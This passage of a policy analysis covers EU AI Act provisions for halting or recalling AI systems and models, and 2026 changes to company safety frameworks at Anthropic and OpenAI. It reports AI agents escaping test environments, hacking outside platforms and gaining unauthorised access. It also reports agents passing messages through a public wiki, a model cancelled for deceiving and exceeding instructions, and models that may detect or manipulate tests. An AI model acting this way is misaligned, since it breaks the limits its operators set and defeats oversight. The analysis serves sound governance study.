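| Authority has sufficient reason for suspicion | None | January 10, 2028 |
| Authority finishes its evaluation | None | March 6 |
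| Company finishes commenting | At least 10 working days | March 20 |
| Company must have corrected, withdrawn or recalled the tool | At most 15 working days after the order | April 10 |
| Authority bans the tool in the Netherlands and notifies the others | "Without undue delay" | April 11 |
| Period for objections ends | 3 months after notification | July 11 |
| Commission decides, if anyone objected | 6 months after notification | October 11 |

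If no one objected, the ban would extend across the EU from July 11, six months after the first suspicion. An objection could lengthen that to nine months, though the Dutch ban would stay in force in the meantime. If the tool had been a prohibited one, the EU-wide ban would start on May 11, or could take until June 10 if there were an objection.

The eight weeks for the evaluation are a guess, because the Act sets no limit. If the evaluation took a year, every later date would move back by about ten months. The company could also release a slightly changed version just before its deadline, and the authority would have to judge whether the change was adequate before imposing a ban. Italy's data protection authority got ChatGPT offline in a day because it could order a halt before completing its investigation. Article 79 gives authorities no comparable power to suspend a system during an evaluation,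 although the general product rules allow faster action against serious risks.

### Duties to stop without an order

Two clauses require operators to act before any authority does. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the system endangers people, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

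Article 26 requires organisations that deploy a high-risk system to suspend it if they have reason to consider that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights. Reasonable suspicion is enough, so a hospital that notices its triage software underrating women's symptoms cannot wait for proof. Deployers must also inform the authority and either the provider or the distributor.

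Read literally, Article 26's suspension clause covers only dangers that arise when an operator uses the system as instructed. Rite Aid fed its face recognition system many poor pictures from security cameras. If a European shop did this against the vendor's instructions, it would break a separate duty to follow them, but the suspension clause would not apply. Neither Article 20 nor Article 26 states what the operator must show before it switches the system back on.

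### Other grounds for an order

National authorities have three further procedures, and the Commission has its own for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products.

| Provision | Who judges | Evidence | What must happen | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20 | Provider | Reason to think the system breaks the rules | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall | No order to appeal against |
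| Article 26 | Deployer | Reason to think instructed use is dangerous | Suspend use | No order to appeal against |
| Article 80 | National authority | Check of the provider's claim that a system is not high-risk | Comply, or face the Article 79 bans | National courts |
| Article 82 | National authority, then the Commission | Evaluation showing a risk despite compliance | Remove the risk | National courts, or EU courts against the Commission |
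| Article 83 | National authority | Missing or faulty formalities | Correct them, or face restriction, withdrawal or recall | National courts |
| Article 93 | Commission | Documents, tests and access to the model | Comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall | EU courts |

Article 83 covers faults such as a missing entry in the EU's database or a missing CE mark, the label by which a provider declares that a product meets EU rules. These faults are weak evidence of danger, but they are easy to prove and give an authority clear grounds to act when a dispute over accuracy might last for years.

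Article 82 is closest to a pure conditional cessation clause. According to the European Commission's *Article 82*, an authority can demand action against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. The Commission then decides whether the national measure is justified, with no fixed deadline. The clause prevents a provider from using a certificate as a complete defence. It also makes outcomes harder to predict, because a company that has followed every rule may still have to change or stop its product.

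### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model "where necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses the request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

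The trigger for a recall under Article 93 is vague. The Commission can demand safeguards against a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The recall power has no such condition of its own, even though recall is the harsher measure. A court would probably still ask whether a milder measure would have worked. The article also sets no condition for ending a recall.

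The European Commission can get unusually good evidence. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. This access can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. It can appoint outside experts after checking their business ties with the provider and its competitors over at least the previous 12 months, whereas Rite Aid chose who tested its biometric systems.

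The same regulation also gives the Commission a faster way to stop a model. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep the model off the market on a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to a breach the Commission has not yet proved. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation took effect on August 10, 2026. The legal basis for this emergency power looks open to challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under two articles that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines, and a provider could argue that a power to halt a model goes beyond such arrangements.

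Before requesting a measure, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter, and can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks the promise. This is a sensible way to avoid a recall, but it rewards a provider that waits until it is under investigation before offering safeguards.

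The fine might not always outweigh the benefit of keeping a model on the market. If a provider earned a fifth of its worldwide revenue from a model's European customers, it would take in as much as the maximum 3% fine from them in about eight weeks. The Commission could perhaps fine the provider again for continuing, but each decision would take time. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

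### Chatbots and the AI Office

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has stronger powers over products that companies build on their own models. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, gave the office sole power to enforce the Act for most of these products. ChatGPT is one, since OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its model. The office also supervises AI within very large online platforms, including Grok on X.

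For these products, the AI Office can inspect business premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. At the maximum rate, the penalties would reach 3% of annual turnover after 219 days and keep growing. There appears to be no equivalent penalty for a provider that ignores a request to recall a model.

Centralised enforcement lets one office act for the whole EU, but national authorities can no longer act first. An authority that wants to stop ChatGPT under the AI Act must ask the AI Office, which has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. In 2023, Italy stopped ChatGPT and restored it within a month. Privacy authorities can still use their own emergency powers, so privacy law may remain the quicker way to suspend a chatbot.

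### What the code of practice requires

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

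That chapter contains a stop clause. A signatory must decide in advance how much systemic risk it will accept. For four risks, it must also define measurable tiers, based at least partly on what a model can do:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The developer must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. It may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

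If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the signatory must reduce them before proceeding. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as far as necessary, add safeguards, and then repeat the whole assessment. Unlike Article 93, the code includes an exit condition: the signatory may proceed once the new assessment shows that the risks are acceptable.

The code also covers development and internal use, whereas withdrawal and recall do little about a model that has never left the developer's own computers. The code's weakness, which if-then commitments have had from the start, is that the developer sets the threshold and judges the result. However, a regulator can now check the developer's reasoning, demand access to the model and reach its own conclusion.

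Signing the code does not prove that a company complies with the Act. The Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and granting no presumption of conformity. The Commission also cannot fine a company merely for breaking the code. It would have to show that the company had breached the Act itself.

### Which powers apply in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Omnibus, which took effect six days before that date, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late.

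| Power or duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| National bans on prohibited practices | In force |
| National bans for breaking transparency rules, such as labelling deepfakes | In force |
| Bans and self-imposed stops for high-risk systems with listed uses, such as hiring | From December 2, 2027 |
| The same for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From August 2, 2028 |
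| Commission powers over general-purpose models | In force since August 2, 2026 |

The postponement covers the rules that define high-risk systems and the duties of their providers and deployers, including Articles 20 and 26. The procedures in Articles 80, 82 and 83 are in a different chapter, so they formally apply. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply yet.

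The Article 79 procedure has a similar problem. It is meant for high-risk systems, prohibited ones and those that break the transparency rules, according to a recital of the Act as reproduced on Springlex. If a hiring tool discriminates against women today, an authority may have good reason to investigate, but it will probably find no breach of the AI Act. It would have to rely on privacy or discrimination law.

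The delay may also have a permanent effect on systems that are already on sale. Under the Omnibus, a company that has lawfully sold even one unit before the relevant date may keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and avoid rules that would bind an identical tool launched a month later. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2030. For systems sold to private customers, the exemption gives providers a reason not to improve old versions, because a major redesign would bring them under the rules.

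General-purpose models released before August 2, 2025 have a shorter exemption, which ends on August 2, 2027, according to WSGR Data Advisor. Models released later have no exemption.

### The ban on nudification apps

Two new prohibitions took effect on December 2, 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. They cover AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material.

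An app intended for either purpose is banned outright. For other systems, the ban works as a conditional cessation clause. A provider may not sell an image generator if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the generator lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. The provider must account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them and respond to reports of misuse. The Omnibus sets no maximum success rate for such attempts, so a provider and a regulator may well disagree about what is sufficient.

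The ban on intimate images covers realistic pictures that expose a person's intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity. It does not cover partly nude pictures that do neither. During the Grok scandal of early 2026, many users asked Grok to put real people in bikinis, and the ban would not cover those pictures, however humiliating they were. The Commission can still use other laws. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of X over Grok under the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

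The prohibition is narrower for deployers. A design studio may keep using an image generator with weak safeguards for lawful work, and breaks the law only if it uses the generator to make the forbidden material. This spares innocent customers, but a ban on new sales alone would leave the unsafe generator in use in many offices. An authority would have to order a recall to remove those copies.

### The Commission's first moves

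In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice, with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 providers received requests, most of which had not been in informal contact with the office. Some questions concerned safety and security, others copyright and transparency.

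Several incidents then made recall a public issue. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In early September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. When a journalist asked the Commission about OpenAI's agents on September 11, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

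Regnier was describing the law and did not announce a recall. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing two of the companies' most capable models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. By early December, there was no public sign that the Commission had restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model.

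Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the hacks happened during tests. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. The agents affected the real world by breaking out of a test, but nobody had planned to test them there.

The Commission has a stronger argument in Article 55, which requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may arise from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The duty to deal with development risks would mean little if all laboratory work were exempt. But a provider could answer that Article 55 applies to a model only after its release. If a court agreed, the Commission could not act against an unreleased model that escaped from a test, though it could if the model escaped after its release.

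### A small office and late national authorities

*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the EU introduced a 38-person enforcement team on July 31, 2026. The team has more than 30 providers to question, or roughly one person per provider. The Omnibus directs the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, subject to the normal budget process. Outside experts can help with testing, but officials must still decide which models to test and must defend any recall in court.

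National readiness is much less clear. Member states were supposed to appoint their authorities by August 2, 2025, but almost a year later EU lawmakers still cited delays in setting them up as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules. A country without a working authority cannot start the Article 79 procedure, so its residents would depend on another country to investigate and then on their own government to apply the resulting ban. The new nudification ban will soon test these authorities, because they are responsible for many small apps that run on another company's model.

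### Leaving the high-risk category

Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider could avoid most of the stop clauses by arguing that its system is not high-risk. Article 6 allows this for listed uses if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. The provider makes and documents this assessment itself, then registers the system in an EU database. The Omnibus kept the registration requirement but reduced the information a provider must supply.

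US agencies use much the same argument when they decide that AI is not the principal basis for a decision. The EU limits the argument more firmly, because a listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. A tool that scores job applicants on their personal traits would therefore almost certainly still be high-risk even if a manager made the final choice. A tool that only converts CVs into a standard format could probably avoid that classification.

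If an authority disagrees with the provider's assessment, Article 80 lets it evaluate the system and order the provider to comply by a deadline. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if the authority shows that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules. That intent is hard to prove when the criteria are vague. A company may therefore save compliance costs by choosing the lower category and complying only if an authority objects. Authorities can at least use the database to decide where to look, which New York City's inspectors could not know.

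For AI inside regulated products, classification depends largely on whether the AI is a safety component. The Omnibus ties a safety function to the system's intended purpose "as determined by the provider", and excludes functions that only assist users or improve performance. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, systems with these excluded functions escape automatic classification only if their failure creates no health or safety risk. A company that sells software to monitor wear on lift cables might describe it as a way to save on maintenance and not as protection against accidents. The software should still be classified automatically if owners rely on it to decide when to replace a cable, but an authority would have to know how they use it.

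### Recalling weights that people have downloaded

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can carry out a recall in minutes. It can block European users by location, though some will get around the block. An open-weight model is harder to recall because anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. The developer can remove the official copy and ask other sites to do the same, but it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded.

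Suppose people have downloaded a model 100,000 times and a recall eliminates 90% of the copies, leaving 10,000. If each remaining owner independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of putting the model back online, the chance that at least one does is about 99.995%. A recall rate that would be considered successful for faulty toasters would therefore barely reduce access to the model.

The law partly allows for the difficulty of recalling an open-weight model. Article 3 defines a recall by what a measure aims to achieve, so a developer might comply by making a serious attempt that fails. That definition covers AI systems, and the Act does not separately define the recall of a model. Under the Omnibus, the right corrective measures for nudification depend on how a company distributes its system, for example through an open-source release. It would be unfair to punish developers for failing to do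 the impossible, but this means open-weight developers may have lighter duties after release because they gave up control.

A recall could still have some effect. Businesses, hospitals and public bodies in the EU would have to stop using the model if an authority ordered them to, and most would probably comply. Large hosting sites would remove it, making it harder for casual users to find. A recall would have the least effect on people who want the model for crime, and they are the main concern if it can help someone plan a cyberattack or make a weapon. A model that dangerous can be reliably stopped only before its weights are public. A developer could first offer the model through its own servers, where it could still withdraw access, and publish the weights only after outside testers have had time to look for serious problems.

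## 2026: Company promises are rewritten and tested

The European Commission can now order a developer to recall a model, but a pause during development still depends mostly on what the developer has promised. The best-known promise of this kind was Anthropic's commitment to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. The company dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Later that year, OpenAI paused some of its training and cancelled the release of a new model. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met one of its own thresholds, but the new policy did not require it to stop.

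### What replaced the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every leading developer should do. Most of the demanding safeguards are now industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

For example, the policy recommends that once AI can dramatically speed up research, developers make a strong case that stolen weights would not significantly raise the risk of a catastrophe, even if a major state backed the thieves. Anthropic's own plan for that stage is more modest. The company plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep central logs of its AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish reports.

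| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Keep existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and report on other risks |
| Duty to delay | If the required safeguards are not ready | If Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards that it has not matched |
| If a rival is careless | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | No duty to delay |
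| Security against state-level thieves | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended to the industry |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Security projects and reports, once the pace of progress doubles |

The rewrite also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy's risk categories and dropped its references to hacking. Williams and Freund, who assessed the new version for the research organisation GovAI, found no explanation for these changes. A few months later, incidents involving hacking led developers to pause work.

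An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the two situations in which the company must still delay development or release. Both concern models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
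- **Its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.

If Anthropic and two competitors are all close to the threshold and one of the competitors is careless, neither duty applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors are not all careful. A pause would also hurt Anthropic the most in this situation.

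The exit condition for a company in the lead is unusual because the stop can end when a rival catches up, even if the model is no safer than before. Anthropic is also required to stop only if it has clear or strong evidence about other companies' unreleased models and safeguards, which those companies have good reasons to keep secret. Without that evidence it can continue, whereas the Rite Aid order required a stop when evidence was missing.

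Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic may also pause when the policy does not require it, which any company can do without a policy. The current text says the company "would strongly consider" such a pause.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic said its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act because the evidence was so uncertain.

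Anthropic also found that governments had moved slowly and that a company acting alone might be unable to meet the strictest standards. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but it thought this would undermine the policy's intent.

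The policy's main argument is that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses influence. Whether a pause would raise the overall risk depends on how rivals are affected. Suppose that five developers each create an independent 1% chance of catastrophe in a year, for a total of about 4.9%. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 3.9%. But if its customers and staff move to a careless rival, whose risk rises to 2.5%, the total rises to 5.4%.

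The argument therefore depends on how much more dangerous one company's pause would make the other companies, and Anthropic gives no estimate of that. All five companies could use the same reasoning to continue, leaving the risk at 4.9% when a joint pause would have removed it. Anthropic accepts this, which is why it calls for regulation. It gave up the promise before keeping it had required a real sacrifice, and it acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which a careful company pauses alone, "has not yet arisen".

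### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Critics complained that Anthropic had made its promise look more binding than it was, and Williams and Freund agree that the company failed to correct that impression. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that its biggest change was moving away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Others replied that the original commitment had been stronger than "implied" suggests.

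The timing gives the critics some support. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Version 3.0 then removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one. But Anthropic had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which covered some of what the old rule would have required in a written case, so changing the rule did not save the company much work on that model.

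Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They considered three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use its exception for careless rivals, which would give it a reason to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and say why. They preferred the last option because they would rather have an honest policy than one the company would not follow.

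They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A real pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and then justifies a release will attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies will drop their own promises without publishing more in return.

Being honest about an unrealistic promise is valuable, but Anthropic had more than these three options. For example, it could have promised a short pause of fixed length, which would have been a much smaller burden than an indefinite one. Williams and Freund suggest other binding commitments it could have kept, such as minimum staffing for safety projects or a board vote before releasing the most capable models.

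### Risk reports and who approves them

In place of the pause, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report assesses the danger that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which helps fill the largest gap in the earlier promises. When Williams and Freund wrote, no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

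The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a report is adequate and whether work may continue. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the case for continuing relies heavily on the risks that rivals are creating anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Since April the trust has been able to demand a review in other cases too, and the reviewers need its approval. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly. Their comments can embarrass the company but come after the executives have made their decision.

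Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public targets and "not hard commitments". According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed one goal in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters. It had expressed "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, so the goal was not trivial. Anthropic sets these goals itself and judges whether it has met them.

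The policy has changed four times since February. In May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to include damage comparable to that of COVID-19, rather than only damage far beyond it. But the model must now be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, whereas significant help was previously enough. The July version lets Anthropic restrict fully unredacted risk reports, previously open to all staff with regular clearance, to as few as 200 employees. It also requires the company to disclose every redaction in the public version. Anthropic still listed the July version as current on December 2.

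### OpenAI pauses some training

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches "Critical" ability. In hacking, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for its forthcoming model Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, it acted without proof that the model had reached the threshold.

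Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of the other work on Astra. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Astra test results and the earlier incident in which its agents hacked Hugging Face.

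Each piece of paused work could resume once it met new rules on internet isolation and monitoring. The monitoring rules include their own stop clause. If an automated monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Few clauses in laws and court orders set such a short deadline or put the burden of proof so clearly on the people who want to continue. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The company wrote these conditions, and it alone judged whether each piece of work had met them.

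That same month, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its August risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By September 2, it had paused some training after hacks by rogue agents (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Neither situation in its appendix involves a security incident, so this pause was probably voluntary.

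OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after its warning. Its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The episode is some evidence against the view that a company cannot pause alone without losing too much ground to competitors, although a delay of a few weeks is a weak test. Anthropic's argument about competition is much stronger for a pause of many months.

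### The cancelled release of Astra 6.1

OpenAI had planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On September 28 it confirmed that it had cancelled the release because the model failed to meet its safety standards in internal tests, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human assistance, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

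Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which measure whether it behaves as its developers intend. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task, according to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

No published account appears to link the cancellation to a particular clause of OpenAI's framework. The framework's thresholds measure a model's capabilities, while these tests measured how it tends to behave. A model that is no better at hacking than its predecessor can still be more dangerous if it is more likely to hack without permission. The decision therefore seems to fall outside OpenAI's written thresholds, although the framework's general duty to keep risks low could support it.

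The decision was credible because OpenAI stood to lose business from it. It came a day before the company's annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson considered the suspicion that OpenAI was seeking publicity, but noted that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

The halt was also narrow. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, although the UK's AI Security Institute reported the same day that the model attacked targets without authorisation in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model as Astra 6.1 while working on the faults. By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI does not appear to have published beforehand the scores a successor had to reach, so outsiders had no agreed condition for ending the halt by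 which to judge the new model.

Jackson approved of the decision but thought OpenAI should not have been the one to make it. The company gains from having the best model on the market, had repeatedly failed to contain its agents, and apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Even if OpenAI keeps making careful decisions, companies trying to catch up have a strong reason not to. The objection applies to every promise that makes the developer the judge, even if the developer has made one good decision.

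### Anthropic meets its acceleration threshold

Anthropic's research threshold is meant to identify the point at which AI speeds up its own development so much that other dangers could arrive very quickly. Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in what AI can do, not in researchers' productivity.

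Under the July version, either of two conditions meets the threshold. The first is that models become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is that the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it had seen before AI contributed significantly to research. For the second condition, automation must also be plausibly responsible for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

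If computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, their combined effect grows ninefold. Doubling the rate fits two such years of growth into one, so the combined effect grows 81-fold.

The July version also excludes the case where progress from other sources has slowed by half and AI tools make up the difference. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before, so the threshold is not met. This makes sense for a threshold aimed at runaway improvement, because a steady rate may stay steady. With the July version, Anthropic had changed the wording of this trigger twice in less than five months, while its models were approaching it.

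On November 10, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace of progress and the models it expected to build rather than on what its current models had done. In an earlier version of the filing, it had said only that this might happen imminently. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a document dated one day before the announcement stated that Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research and the earlier document concerns a single model.

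The announcement obliged Anthropic to carry out the security projects, logging, testing and reporting in its plan, but not to pause. A company in the lead would have had to delay only if there was clear evidence that no competitor was close, and OpenAI's president had said in September that he believed his company had already reached artificial general intelligence. It is uncertain whether the strict duty to obtain an outside review applied, because it covers reports on a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had not named such a model. Its plan for this stage does include an outside review.

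According to Williams and Freund, one reason Anthropic gave for the rewrite was that burdensome consequences discourage a company from declaring that it has crossed a threshold. The November announcement fits that view, since it came after the company had greatly reduced those consequences. The filing may also have encouraged the company to be candid, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. But if a threshold is easy to admit to because crossing it stops nothing, it only gives a warning and no longer works as a stop clause.

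EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised in its October roadmap to propose policies on the speed of AI research. The company now thinks rules against releasing dangerous models may not be enough if research itself moves too fast.

### Assessors inside the companies

Five days before Anthropic's announcement, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but concluded that the August report had understated how much research was accelerating. If the models had crossed the threshold by July 15, Anthropic recognised it almost four months late. Under a policy that required a pause at the threshold, the pause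 would have been delayed by the same amount.

METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In a companion assessment, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's review, but METR could disclose that redactions were made and whether its conclusions depended on them. In the companion assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up. The public therefore cannot check much of METR's reasoning.

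On October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees' access. It compared the six to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The White House has since obtained a promise from six companies, including these two, to hire outside auditors.

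These arrangements are a clear improvement on PwC's assessments of Facebook, which relied heavily on management's own assertions. Assessors who work inside a company can notice what its reports leave out. But the comparison with bank examiners overstates their power, because bank examiners work for an authority that can restrict a bank's business, while these assessors can only investigate, advise and publish. They also have access only if the company agrees. Newer models are also harder to evaluate, and Anthropic warns in its policy that they may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

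### How state laws enforce a company's own framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises legally binding. The largest frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If a developer breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

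Neither law sets a capability threshold or requires the framework to include a pause. SB 53 lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. The state can punish a company for breaking a promise in its current framework, but a company that expects to miss one of its own conditions can rewrite it first. The law may encourage vaguer promises, because precise ones are easier to enforce.

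Anthropic meets its statutory duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and leaves its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. California could enforce a pause under SB 53 only if the Frontier Compliance Framework included a commitment to pause.

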